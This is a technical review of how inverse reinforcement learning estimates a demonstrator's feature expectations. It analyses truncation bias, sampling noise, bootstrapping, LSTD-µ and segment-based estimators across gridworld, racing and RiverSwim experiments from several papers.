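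### Fifty steps compared with an infinite run

The Monte Carlo estimate sums over the H steps of each recording. For the learner, the algorithms use flow equations, in which the discounted number of visits to a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits that lead into it. These equations describe a run that never ends. Boularias and Chaib-Draa point out that the algorithms then take the difference between the H-step total and the total for an endless run.

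After 50 steps, a recording has counted 1 − γ⁵⁰ of the total discounted weight. That is 39% at γ = 0.99, 92% at γ = 0.95 and 99.5% at γ = 0.9. The paper gives no discount factor for its experiments, so the mismatch may have been large or negligible. (The printed formula also multiplies the first step by γ instead of 1. If the program did the same, every estimate was too low by a further factor of γ.)

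Cutting recordings short mostly removes weight from what the demonstrator does late. Suppose it walks for 30 steps, reaches a goal region and stays there. At γ = 0.99, its true feature expectations are 26.0 for the rest of the grid and 74.0 for the goal. Recordings of 50 steps give 26.0 and 13.5. The goal's share of the total drops from 74% to 34%, and adding more recordings of the same length doesn't correct this.

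One of the two algorithms, maximum margin planning, looks for weights under which the demonstrator's policy beats every alternative. The required margin grows with the number of actions on which the two policies differ. The algorithm minimizes

c(w) = max over π of [w·µ(π) + L(π)] − w·µ̂,

where L(π) is the discounted number of actions on which π departs from the demonstrator. (A penalty on large weights comes in below.) The gradient is µ(π⁺) − µ̂, where π⁺ is the policy that attains the maximum. If the weights are right, π⁺ is the demonstrator's own policy. With accurate feature expectations the gradient is then zero and the search stops. With the truncated estimate, the gradient for the goal region is 74.0 − 13.5 = 60.5, so the program keeps lowering the goal's weight until some other policy takes over. The weights the designer wants are not a solution.

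The other algorithm, linear programming apprenticeship learning, assumes positive weights that add up to 1. It maximizes the smallest surplus of the learner's total over the demonstrator's estimated total on any feature. On a grid covered by regions, every policy's totals add up to 100 at γ = 0.99, while the estimated totals add up to 39.5. The program therefore spreads the remaining 60.5 units of time over the regions as evenly as the agent's movement allows. With 16 regions, each gets about 3.8 units more than the demonstrator's estimate, including regions that the demonstrator avoided.

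### What the algorithms earned

Boularias and Chaib-Draa report the average reward per step over 1,000 trials of 50 steps. "Margin" and "linear" stand for the two algorithms, and "bootstrapped" marks the authors' modified versions, which use the known transition probabilities to fill in what the recordings lack.

| Grid | Features | Demonstrator | Nearest neighbours | Margin, Monte Carlo | Margin, bootstrapped | Linear, Monte Carlo | Linear, bootstrapped |
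|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 16 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.000 | 0.468 | 0.038 | 0.157 |
| 16×16 | 64 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.000 | 0.525 | 0.026 | 0.435 |
| 16×16 | 256 | 0.399 | 0.406 | 0.054 | 0.383 | 0.056 | 0.171 |
| 24×24 | 64 | 0.521 | 0.633 | 0.000 | 0.522 | 0.015 | 0.277 |
| 24×24 | 144 | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.012 | 0.525 | 0.040 | 0.443 |
| 24×24 | 576 | 0.310 | 0.281 | 0.097 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.035 |

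On the smallest problem, the demonstrator earns 0.467 per step, maximum margin planning with Monte Carlo estimates earns nothing, and the bootstrapped version earns 0.468.

The nearest-neighbour column comes from a classifier that uses neither rewards nor feature expectations. In a state with no recorded action, it takes a majority vote among the closest states that have one. It does well because neighbouring cells on an open grid usually call for the same move. The ten recordings therefore contained enough information to act well on these grids, and much of it was lost when the algorithms reduced them to feature averages. (The classifier's 0.633 on one grid is a fifth above the score of a demonstrator that is supposed to be optimal. A policy that is optimal for the discounted total need not have the best 50-step average, but this is a large gap, and the paper doesn't comment on it.)

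In the last row, bootstrapping did worse than Monte Carlo with both algorithms. Boularias and Chaib-Draa explain that each of the 576 features is active in only one cell, so the demonstrations provide too little information about the rewards of unvisited cells. But the 16×16 grid with 256 features also has one feature per cell, and the bootstrapped version of maximum margin planning reached 96% of the demonstrator's score there. The number of cells probably matters as well, since ten runs of 50 steps could in principle visit all 256 cells but not all 576.

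Boularias and Chaib-Draa expect any algorithm that uses the same estimate to fail in a similar way. Abbeel and Ng's results make this doubtful, since their feature matching came close to the demonstrator after a few trajectories on a 128×128 grid with noisier moves. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why the results conflict.

### Missing steps or missing states

The recordings are short, which biases the estimate. They are also few, so many states never appear in the data, but these gaps are sampling noise. If each run has a 10% chance of entering a region, a set of ten runs misses it entirely 35% of the time. Other sets visit it too often, and the average over all possible sets is correct apart from the bias from the short recordings.

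The two problems also depend on different quantities. In a five-cell corridor at γ = 0.99, 50 steps cover every state but omit 61% of the discounted weight. On a 24×24 grid at γ = 0.5, 50 steps capture almost all of the weight but leave most cells unvisited.

The gridworld experiment can't separate the effects of truncation bias and sampling noise, because every Monte Carlo result uses data with both problems and bootstrapping corrects both at once. A comparison that could separate them would have been easy to run, since the demonstrator's policy is known. One version of the algorithm would receive the exact expected total of the first 50 steps, which has the bias but no noise. Another would receive ten recordings long enough to make truncation negligible, which have the noise but hardly any bias.

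In the paper's racing experiments, a state consists of a car's position and velocity. Reaching the finish earns a high reward, each move carries a small penalty, and leaving the road carries a large one. On one track, the car always starts in the same place and each recording lasts 20 steps. On the other, the start is random and each recording lasts 40 steps. With between 2 and 12 recordings, maximum margin planning with Monte Carlo estimates did well on the track with the fixed start and failed on the one with random starts. The bootstrapped version was nearly optimal on both. The linear programming method failed on both even when bootstrapped, because its policies favored features such as hitting obstacles.

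At γ = 0.99, the first 20 steps carry 18% of the total discounted weight and the first 40 carry 33%. If truncation were the main problem, the track with the shorter recordings should have been harder. Boularias and Chaib-Draa attribute the difference to coverage, because a few runs from a fixed start visit most of the states that the car can reach. This is plausible but not conclusive, because truncation may have removed little from the fixed-start recordings. All the finishing times they plot for that track are between 20 and 34 steps, so a 20-step recording may contain nearly a whole race, and little is missing from it if nothing happens after the finish.

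### How many runs it takes to see every state

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a bound that isolates the effect of coverage. Many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, and they propose using the centroid, which is the average over a suitably bounded set of these rewards. For a deterministic, optimal demonstrator, the centroid assigns reward 1 to the action the demonstrator takes in each state it visits and 0 to every other action in that state. Learning this reward exactly requires observing the demonstrator's action once in each of those states.

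Let p be the smallest probability, over the states the demonstrator can reach, that a single run of H steps visits the state. N independent runs all miss a given state with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−pN). With S reachable states, the chance of missing at least one is at most S·exp(−pN). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability δ gives

N ≥ ln(S/δ)/p.

The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula. Longer runs help only by raising p, and they require more steps, so Lazzati and Metelli describe a trade-off in choosing H.

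Suppose the demonstrator's failed moves can eventually take it to any cell. A run of 50 steps visits at most 50 different cells, so on the 16×16 grid p can't exceed 50/256, or 20%. With δ = 0.05, the formula then requires at least 44 runs, and on the 24×24 grid at least 108. The real requirement would be far higher, because a demonstrator heading for a goal rarely visits the far corners. (The theorem itself assumes that H is at least the number of states, which ensures that p is above zero. The argument also works for shorter runs as long as each of them has some chance of visiting every reachable state.)

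Feature matching does not require demonstrations that visit every cell. A cell that the demonstrator enters once in a thousand runs contributes almost nothing to µ_D. Such cells matter for methods like bootstrapping, which need the demonstrator's action in every cell and so require an assumption about the cells that the demonstrations never visit.

### Filling in the demonstrator's policy

Bootstrapped maximum margin planning replaces the estimated value w·µ̂ with a computed one. The program finds the policy with the highest value under the current weights among those that take the demonstrator's recorded action in every recorded state, and uses that policy's value as the demonstrator's. It calculates discounted visits from the known transition probabilities over an infinite run, so nothing is truncated. This takes about twice as long because each iteration solves two planning problems.

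The program assumes that in unvisited states the demonstrator would do whatever is best under the current weights, so its estimate of the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward it is still fitting. A wrong reward can produce a wrong completion of the policy, which then makes that reward look right. With this dependence, the cost function is no longer convex, so the search can stop at a local minimum. Boularias and Chaib-Draa bound the number of local minima by the number of actions raised to the number of unvisited states. With four actions and 156 of 256 cells unvisited, this bound is about 10⁹⁴. It falls to one when the demonstrations cover every state. Boularias and Chaib-Draa also prove that if the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one under the true reward, then some positive multiple of that reward is a local minimum, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the search finds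 it.

In the gridworld tests, the demonstrator is optimal and the dynamics are known, as the method assumes. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the method turns part of the demonstrator gap into estimation bias, because bootstrapping keeps the mistakes in the recordings but assumes optimal behaviour in states they don't show. A Monte Carlo average of complete runs would not have this bias. Suppose a failed move can push the agent into a corner that no recording shows. The real demonstrator would take 20 steps to reach the goal from there, and the best policy takes five. At γ = 0.95, the demonstrator's discounted time at the goal from that corner is 7.2, but the program computes 15.5. More recordings correct this only if one of them enters the corner. An error in the transition probabilities is worse, because it distorts the computed visits even when the recordings show every state.

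The bootstrapped linear programming method doesn't need an optimal demonstrator. For each feature separately, it finds the highest total that any policy consistent with the recordings could reach, and it requires the learner to do well against all these totals at once. This preserves the worst-case guarantee, but it makes the learner pursue features that may be worthless, which explains its middling scores.

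Boularias and Chaib-draa (2013) later described two ways to extend a small set of demonstrations in *Apprenticeship Learning with Few Examples*. The first is to learn a reward from the demonstrations and generate more examples from the optimal policy for that reward, which again assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The second is to transfer the demonstrator's actions to unvisited parts of the state space by matching the structure of the graph that connects the states, which assumes that similar-looking parts of the environment call for similar actions.

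### Summing both sides over the same steps

A simpler fix for the horizon mismatch is to stop the learner's sum at step H as well. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same finite horizon on both sides of the matching condition in its derivation. The average of 50-step recordings is then an unbiased estimate of the demonstrator's expected total over 50 steps. The fix needs no assumption about the demonstrator's skill, but it doesn't improve coverage, so the sampling noise from ten runs remains.

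The drawback of this approach is that the policy depends on time. The program works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, and computes a separate rule for each step. On the 16×16 grid, the policy must therefore cover 50 × 256 = 12,800 combinations of time and cell instead of 256 cells.

The model also gives the learned policy no reward for preparing for step 51. A demonstrator who is still ten steps from the goal when the recording stops was walking there for a reward that the model doesn't count. The fit has to account for those last steps in some other way, for example by giving weight to the cells along the route. Part of the mismatch therefore remains, but in the model of how the demonstrator chooses actions instead of in the estimate of µ. It does the most harm when recordings are short compared with the time the task takes. Recording until the missing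 tail is negligible avoids both problems, but by Abbeel and Ng's rule that can take hundreds of steps at γ = 0.99.

### Planning less far ahead on purpose

A designer can also lower the discount factor for both the demonstrator and the learner. At γ = 0.9, a 50-step recording misses only 0.5% of the discounted weight, so the truncation bias nearly vanishes. But the learner then matches a different quantity. In the example with the goal 30 steps away, the goal's share of the total falls from 74% at γ = 0.99 to 4% at γ = 0.9, so the estimate is accurate but barely reflects that the demonstrator was walking to the goal.

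Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a shorter horizon for another reason, which is that it reduces overfitting when data are scarce. They assume N state-action pairs from an optimal, deterministic demonstrator whose true discount factor is γ₀. The learner fits a reward with a smaller discount factor g. Apart from a constant for the maximum reward, their bound on the loss in value is

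2/(1 − g)² · √( ln(S·|Π_g|/2δ) / 2N ) + (γ₀ − g)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − g)),

where S is the number of states and |Π_g| counts the policies that some reward makes optimal at discount g. The term with N in it is the cost of limited data. It grows with g and shrinks as data accumulate. The other term is the cost of planning too short-sightedly, and it vanishes when g = γ₀. The best g is therefore often somewhere below γ₀.

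The bound shows the direction of the effect but not its size. At γ₀ = 0.99, with a maximum reward of 1, no loss can exceed 100, and the short-sightedness term alone is 90 at g = 0.9. The claim that |Π_g| grows with g also depends on how one reads the definition of Π_g. A reward of 1 for a policy's own actions and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at every discount factor, so if all such rewards are allowed, the number of policies doesn't change with g. The claim holds only if the best immediate action in each state is fixed. The factor 1/(1 − g)² favours a smaller g either way.

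The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues used grids of 10×10 and 15×15 cells with a few rewarded goals, plus two environments in which the reward depends on nearby objects. The true discount factor was 0.99. They tried 20 smaller values with two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, one of them maximum entropy, and counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the demonstrator's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data. It fell sharply as data were added, then gradually rose. Cross-validation, which fits the reward on 80% of the data and checks it on the rest, gave values that performed almost as well as the best ones.

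Their measure counts a wrong action in a remote corner as heavily as one on the main route, so it doesn't measure lost value. Their theory also treats the data as sampled state-action pairs, with no totals for truncation to shorten, so the results support a shorter horizon only as a remedy for noise. Whether it is also a good remedy for truncation depends on how far away the demonstrator's goals are.

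### From an error in µ to an error in the weights

All these errors in µ̂ end up in the learned reward. For maximum margin planning, Boularias and Chaib-Draa relate the two in their Proposition 1. It uses the cost function c(w) from above with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. Let ŵ be the weights that minimize this cost for the estimated µ̂, and let Δµ be the error in µ̂. The proposition states that if

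‖Δµ‖ < (c(w) − c(ŵ))/ε

for every w at distance ε from ŵ, then the weights computed from accurate feature expectations lie within ε of ŵ.

The proof compares the cost at ŵ with the cost at any w a distance ε away. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, correcting µ̂ changes the difference c(w) − c(ŵ) by at most ε‖Δµ‖. If the cost rises by more than this in every direction, it still rises after the correction, so the corrected minimum must lie within ε of ŵ. The flatter the cost function, the further a small error in µ̂ can move the weights. The penalty makes the cost rise by at least (λ/2)ε² at distance ε, which gives ‖Δw‖ ≤ 2‖Δµ‖/λ. Boularias and Chaib-Draa note that without the penalty, the solution sits at a corner of a piecewise linear function, and a small change in µ̂ can make it jump to another corner.

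For maximum entropy models, calculus gives a sharper rule. The fit makes the model's feature expectations µ(w) equal µ̂. In a deterministic world, differentiating the probability of a path with feature totals f(ζ) with respect to w multiplies it by f(ζ) − µ(w). The derivative of µ(w) is therefore the average of f(ζ)(f(ζ) − µ(w))ᵀ over the model's paths, which is the covariance matrix of the feature totals. A small change in the weights changes the feature expectations by Δµ ≈ Cov·Δw, and so

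Δw ≈ Cov⁻¹Δµ.

Two features may nearly always occur together, such as time on gravel and time in the north-east corner, where almost all the gravel is. If each total has variance 1 under the model and their correlation is 0.99, overestimating both by 0.01 raises both weights by 0.005. Overestimating only the gravel total by 0.01 raises the gravel weight by 0.50 and lowers the corner weight by 0.50. True weights of 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.80 and −0.20, so the learned reward penalizes a corner that the demonstrator likes. This hardly affects behaviour on the original grid, because the two features rarely occur separately there. On a new map with gravel elsewhere, the learner would avoid the corner.

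Sampling noise does less harm here than its size suggests, because when the two totals move together, so do the errors in their averages, and the difference between the averages is quite precise. With 100 recordings, each average has a standard error of 0.1, and each weight has a standard error of 0.71. The weights are most sensitive to the difference between the averages, and truncation biases that difference if it cuts off gravel at the end of the walk but leaves the time in the corner almost unchanged. A bias of 0.01 in one feature is a tenth of that average's standard error, too small to notice, but it shifts the weights by 0.50, which is 70% of their standard error. With 10,000 recordings, the standard error in the weights falls to 0.07, but the bias still shifts them by 0.50.

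The rule holds only if some choice of weights reproduces µ̂ and the covariance matrix is invertible. Δµ must also be small, unless the totals follow a normal distribution, because then the covariance doesn't change with w. The matrix isn't invertible when the regions cover the whole grid, because their features always add up to 1 and raising every weight equally changes nothing. Noise in complete recordings never affects that sum, but truncation does, and then no weights can reproduce µ̂.

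In a world with random transitions, a different matrix applies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it contains only variation from the demonstrator's own choices, not from lucky or unlucky transitions. It captures how much each action raises the expected feature totals above their average in that state. They also prove a version of the rule as an inequality. If the fitted weights are already close to the right ones, the error in the weights is at most 1.58 times the error in the feature expectations, when measured in units that take the matrix into account. The directions in which the matrix is zero are exactly the changes of weights that leave the optimal behaviour unchanged.

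This explains why random transitions make Monte Carlo estimates worse, as Boularias and Chaib-Draa observed. Random transitions add noise to µ̂ without making the cost function steeper, so the same number of recordings determines the weights less precisely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that fitting the probability of the recorded actions directly would avoid this extra noise, but that objective can have several local minima when transitions are random. Bootstrapping also uses the transition probabilities to remove this noise from the estimate, but its objective isn't convex either.

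In their main theorem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recordings, assuming the recordings are independent and run to the task's full horizon. The inequality behind the theorem holds for any error in µ̂, including a bias, but the 1/n rate holds only for the noise. With truncated recordings, the squared error falls at first and then levels off at a value set by the bias, which can be large when some features are hard to tell apart.

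## One long run in the RiverSwim problem

The gridworld recordings were too short for their discount factor, but a recording can also be much longer than its discount factor makes useful. In *Unbiased Efficient Feature Counts for Inverse RL*, Donahue, Crowe and colleagues made 200 estimates of feature expectations, each from a single run of 3,000 steps in RiverSwim, a standard test problem. Their river has ten states, numbered 0 to 9, and a run starts in state 0 or state 9 with equal probability. In each state the swimmer can swim forward or backward, and the current tends to push it back. Rewards are greater further upstream, and the demonstrator follows the optimal policy of always swimming forward, so there is no demonstrator gap.

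The paper gives no discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the discounted weight, and the other 2,541 steps share the remaining 1%. Truncation is harmless here, since the missing tail is less than a trillionth of the total. (At γ = 0.999 it would be 5%.)

The Monte Carlo estimate's main weakness is sampling noise, because it uses only one run. Let µ₀ and µ₉ be the feature expectations when starting from state 0 and from state 9. The demonstrator's true feature expectations are µ_D = ½µ₀ + ½µ₉, but a single run starts in only one of these states. Even if everything after the start went exactly as expected, the estimate would be off by half the difference between µ₀ and µ₉. This error is noise rather than bias because it averages out over many runs with random starts. Recording the same run for longer doesn't reduce it.

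### LSTD-µ: solving an equation for µ

*Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (Klein, Geist and Pietquin, 2011) proposed LSTD-µ, a method that uses every step of a recording equally, however late it comes. It adapts least-squares temporal differences, an existing technique for estimating the value of a policy. The method is meant to avoid Monte Carlo simulation, which needs full trajectories from the expert and a simulator for the other policies.

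Write µ(s, a) for the expected discounted feature totals when a run starts with action a in state s and then follows the policy. These totals consist of the features collected now plus the discounted totals from the next step onwards:

µ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ · E[ µ(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's action there. This is a Bellman equation, the equation that relates the value of a state to the values of its successors, with a feature in place of the reward. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l’apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, sets out the algorithm:

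1. Choose a second set of features, ψ(s, a), and assume that µ(s, a) = Zᵀψ(s, a) for some unknown matrix Z.
2. For every recorded transition, add ψ(s, a)(ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′))ᵀ to a matrix A and ψ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ to a matrix B.
3. Compute Z = (A + λI)⁻¹B, where λ is a small positive number that keeps the inversion stable.

Averaging the resulting µ(s, a) over the starting states then gives the policy's feature expectations.

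If ψ has one entry for each state-action pair and λ is close to zero, the method amounts to estimating the transition probabilities from the recording and computing µ from them. Suppose a river has only a bottom and a top, and the feature equals 1 at the top. The recording contains 40 transitions from the bottom, 10 of them to the top, and 100 from the top, 10 of them to the bottom. With γ = 0.9, the equations are

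x_bottom = 0.9 · (0.75 x_bottom + 0.25 x_top),
x_top = 1 + 0.9 · (0.1 x_bottom + 0.9 x_top).

Solving the equations gives 5.4 for a start at the bottom and 7.8 for a start at the top, so the estimate for an even mix of starts is 6.6. This estimate uses all 140 transitions. Cutting the recording short loses some transitions, but the equations still describe a run that never ends, so there is no truncation bias.

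LSTD-µ can have a different bias. In larger problems ψ has far fewer entries than there are state-action pairs, so there may be no matrix Z that reproduces the true µ. Klein adapts an existing error bound to this case. With N transitions and d entries in ψ, the error is at most a constant plus a term that shrinks roughly as √(d/N). The constant measures how badly ψ fits µ, and more data doesn't reduce it. The bound applies to the average error over the states in the recording. If the swimmer rarely visits state 0, this average can be small even when the estimate of µ₀, which makes up half of µ_D, is poor.

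Klein tested LSTD-µ on balancing an inverted pendulum. One version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm used LSTD-µ to compute the candidate policies' feature expectations, and another used a simulator with negligible noise. Over 100 repetitions, the two versions improved in the same way as the amount of data grew. Klein concludes that the reinforcement learning step, which needed more data than LSTD-µ, was the bottleneck. Both versions took the demonstrator's own feature expectations from a Monte Carlo average, so the test didn't cover using LSTD-µ to estimate them, which is the use that matters in RiverSwim.

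### Restarting the discount

Donahue and colleagues propose two methods that need no second set of features. The simpler one, Estimation by Deterministic Length Segments, starts a new segment whenever the run visits a possible starting state:

1. Find every visit to a state j in which a run can start, and let N_j be the number of these visits.
2. From each visit, compute the discounted feature total up to the end of the recording, with the discount starting again at 1.
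3. Average the N_j totals for each starting state, then weight the averages by α_j, the probability of starting in state j.

In an example in the paper, runs can start in states 0 and 1, and the recording visits states 0, 5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 2, 5, 0 and 4. This gives two segments from state 0, with ten and two steps, and one from state 1, with five steps. The segments overlap, but the Markov property justifies using each one on its own.

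Klein used a similar idea earlier, estimating µ at every step of a recording by the discounted total from that step to the end. Klein warns that these estimates get worse near the end and are noisy when transitions are random. Averaging over many visits reduces the noise, but segments that start near the end are still too short. If the restarts are spread evenly over 3,000 steps, the segments miss 3.3% of the discounted weight on average at γ = 0.99. The method therefore has much less noise than the plain estimate from the same run, but it has a small truncation bias that the plain estimate doesn't.

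How much less depends on how often the run returns to each starting state. The paper doesn't give the transition probabilities, but if the forward-swimming demonstrator moves up twice as often as the current carries it down, in the long run it spends half its time in state 9 and 1/1023 of its time in state 0, or about three steps in 3,000. The visits to state 0 tend to come close together, so their segments are nearly identical. A run that starts in state 9 may never reach state 0, and then half of the estimate is missing. A strong current would cause the same problem with state 9.

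The segment methods also use the starting probabilities α_j, which the plain estimate doesn't, so some of their advantage comes from extra information. Two ordinary recordings, one from each starting state, would have removed much of the plain estimate's error too.

### Replacing the discount with a random stop

The other method, Estimation by Stochastic Length Segments, draws a random length C for each segment and adds up the features over C steps without discounting. C has a geometric distribution, P(C = l) = γ^(l−1)(1 − γ), as if the segment stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ.

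Number the steps of a segment from 1. Step t is included only if the segment continued after each of the t − 1 steps before it, which has probability γ^(t−1). If the length doesn't depend on what happens in the run, the expected plain sum is

E[ Σ φ(s_t) over t = 1, …, C ] = Σₜ P(C ≥ t) · E[φ(s_t)] = Σₜ γ^(t−1) E[φ(s_t)].

The right-hand side is the definition of the feature expectations. The chance of reaching a step before the random stop equals the discount on that step, so the random stop replaces the discount exactly.

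Stopping at random adds noise. With γ = 0.9, a feature that always equals 1 has a discounted total of 10 in every endless run. With a random stop, the total is C, which averages 10 but has a standard deviation of 9.5. At γ = 0.99, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 99.5, so the mean of 300 segments still has a standard error of 5.7.

Random stopping is useful when someone is still collecting data. At γ = 0.99, an experimenter who stops each run at random after an average of 100 steps gets an unbiased estimate, whereas Abbeel and Ng's rule needs 688 steps per run to keep the truncation error to at most 0.1. Applying random stops to an existing recording has no such benefit. Averaged over all the lengths that could have been drawn, each step of the fixed recording is weighted by exactly its discount, which gives the deterministic-length estimate. The two estimators therefore have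 the same expected value, including the same loss at the end of the recording, and the random lengths only add noise. Either both estimators are biased or neither is, although Donahue and colleagues describe the deterministic version as biased and the random version as unbiased.

### Errors and returns

Donahue and colleagues measured the distance between each estimate and the true feature expectations. They also ran two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms on the estimates, Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm and linear programming apprenticeship learning, and measured the return of the learned policies under the true reward.

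| Estimator | Error, printed as L1 | Error, printed as L2 | Return, max-margin | Return, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 4.91 ± 2.11 | 6.41 ± 2.09 | 2.508 ± 0.522 | 2.297 ± 0.756 |
| LSTD-µ | 2.94 ± 0.00 | 4.34 ± 0.00 | 0.772 ± 0.000 | 0.778 ± 0.000 |
| Segments to the end | 1.08 ± 0.02 | 2.08 ± 0.01 | 3.166 ± 0.000 | 3.230 ± 0.000 |
| Segments of random length | 1.17 ± 0.00 | 2.29 ± 0.00 | 3.051 ± 0.001 | 3.230 ± 0.000 |

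The L1 error adds up the absolute errors of all the features, and the L2 error is the Euclidean distance. The L1 error of a vector can't be smaller than its L2 error, so the two columns are probably swapped. The ranking is the same in both columns.

The segment methods had roughly a quarter or a third of the Monte Carlo error, and their learned policies earned the highest returns. Deterministic segments had slightly smaller errors than random ones, which is consistent with random lengths only adding noise.

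LSTD-µ had a smaller error than the Monte Carlo estimate but led to by far the worst policies. A better estimate of µ therefore doesn't always give a better policy. This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which only bounds the worst case.

The direction of the error matters more than its size. Suppose the features are discounted time in the lower and upper parts of the river, γ is 0.9, and the swimmer spends the rest of its time in between. Always swimming forward gives (3, 5) and always swimming backward gives (6, 2). The learner must choose the policy closer to its estimate. If the estimate is (0, 2), it is 4.2 away from the true value, (3, 5), but 6 away from the backward policy, so the learner correctly swims forward. If the estimate is (5, 3), the error is only 2.8, but the backward policy is 1.4 away, so the learner swims the wrong way. Underestimating the time in both parts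 equally doesn't affect the choice, but shifting time from the upper part to the lower part can reverse it.

The spreads in the table fit this explanation. With Monte Carlo, both the error and the returns varied a lot between runs, so some runs must have led to fairly good policies. The returns from LSTD-µ hardly varied, which suggests that its error pointed in the same harmful direction every time. Donahue and colleagues suspect that the Bellman equation generalizes badly to unvisited states, and call for further analysis. A poor choice of ψ could have the same effect, and they don't describe the ψ they used.

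### Whether the segment estimate is unbiased

Donahue and colleagues state a theorem that the random-length estimate is unbiased if the run is "sufficiently long". Their proof moves the expectation inside a sum over the N_j visits and then cancels the sum against the factor 1/N_j. These steps would be valid if N_j were fixed in advance, but N_j depends on the run, and runs with many visits to a starting state can differ systematically from runs with few.

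A small example shows the resulting bias. Every run starts in state A. At each step it stays in A with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to state B, where it remains forever. The feature equals 1 in A, and γ is 0.9. The true feature expectation is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.82. Half of all runs leave A immediately and give an estimate of 1. A run with three visits to A contains segments worth 2.71, 1.9 and 1, which average 1.87. Over all possible runs, the expected estimate is

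10 · (1 − 9 · (ln 2 + ln 0.55)) = 1.42.

Every run in this example lasts forever, so a longer recording can't help. The estimator gives each run the same influence, but the runs that stay in A for a long time contain most of the visits to A. Averaging the estimates from a million runs would still give 1.42. Adding up the segment totals of all the runs and then dividing by the total number of visits would give close to 1.82.

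In RiverSwim the swimmer can always return to both starting states, so the bias fades as a single run gets longer, though slowly if one of the two states is rarely visited. The experimenter can make the estimate exactly unbiased by fixing the number of restarts in advance, say 20 from each starting state, and recording until every segment has reached its random stopping point. Each segment then has the right expected total, and the estimator divides by a constant.

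The spreads also suggest that most of the random-length error of 1.17 is bias, meaning the same error in every run. If the error were noise spread evenly over the ten states, its size would vary from run to run by about a fifth, or roughly 0.25, but the printed spread is 0.00. Noise can have a constant size in special cases, such as when it flips between two opposite values, but many random segment lengths are unlikely to produce that.

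Some of the discrepancies are in the printed method. The formula adds up C + 1 steps where the proof adds up C, so with the proof's definition of C, the constant feature at γ = 0.9 has an expected total of 11 instead of 10. The pseudocode for the random lengths never divides by the number of visits, so its result grows with the length of the recording, and the more frequently visited starting state dominates it. The pseudocode for the deterministic lengths also leaves out the division, and it overwrites the estimate at every step instead of adding to it. The program behind the table presumably had neither flaw, since its errors would otherwise have been far larger.

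Donahue and colleagues' new contribution is a way to get many segments from one long run, which reduces noise. They also believe that theirs is the first unbiased method for estimating feature expectations, but the plain average over complete runs is already unbiased, and Klein had already described the Monte Carlo estimator as unbiased apart from truncation.

### Successor features and shorter pieces

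*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) later replaced the linear formula in LSTD-µ with a neural network trained to output µ(s, a), also called successor features. The training target for each recorded transition is φ(s, a) + γµ(s′, a′), computed with the network's current estimate of µ. If s′ ends the task, the target is φ(s, a) alone, so a program that treats the end of a recording as the end of the task would reintroduce truncation bias.

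The network learns its own internal features, so nobody has to choose ψ by hand, but it still needs data from the relevant states. The recordings come only from the expert, so the network has to extrapolate if a candidate policy visits states the expert did not. Lee and colleagues warn that its estimates will then be heavily biased, and they therefore start the search from an imitation of the expert.

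Lee and colleagues compared methods on three control tasks (Mountain Car, Cart Pole and Acrobot) with between 1 and 1,000 recorded episodes. Their method came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the data that LSTD-µ and a related method needed, although all the methods had the same initial policy and features. They attribute the poor results of LSTD-µ to its dependence on how well the data cover the states. They measured the performance of the learned policies, averaged over five trials, rather than the error in µ, and RiverSwim shows that these two measures can rank methods differently.

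*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) reuses later parts of a single demonstration in another way. Its maximum entropy method learns costs by making the demonstration more probable than a set of alternative trajectories. It repeats this comparison with the demonstration and the alternatives all starting at a later time and running to the end, and gives shorter pieces less weight. These pieces resemble the deterministic segments, but they are used in the likelihood rather than to estimate µ. The demonstration and the alternatives in each comparison cover the same time steps, so there is no horizon mismatch.

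In a simulated task with a moving point and four obstacles, the basic method failed completely. Adding the shorter pieces let some trajectories reach the target. The trajectories reliably reached it without collisions only after Mehrdad and colleagues also added a check on each update and a penalty on large updates. On a robot arm with 37 cost features, they left out the shorter pieces because the full trajectories were sufficient.

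### Correcting the bias and measuring the noise

None of these methods gives a confidence interval for its estimate. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) derives confidence intervals for the value of a policy and related quantities. A feature expectation is one of these, since it is the value of a policy when the feature is the reward.

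Their approach begins with a flexible estimate of µ, for example from a neural network, and then corrects it. For each recorded transition, a program computes the residual

φ(s, a) + γµ̂(s′, a′) − µ̂(s, a).

The residuals average zero in every state if µ̂ is correct, and tend to be positive if it is too low. The program weights each residual by the policy's discounted visit frequency for that state-action pair, relative to the pair's frequency in the data. It then adds the weighted average to the original estimate.

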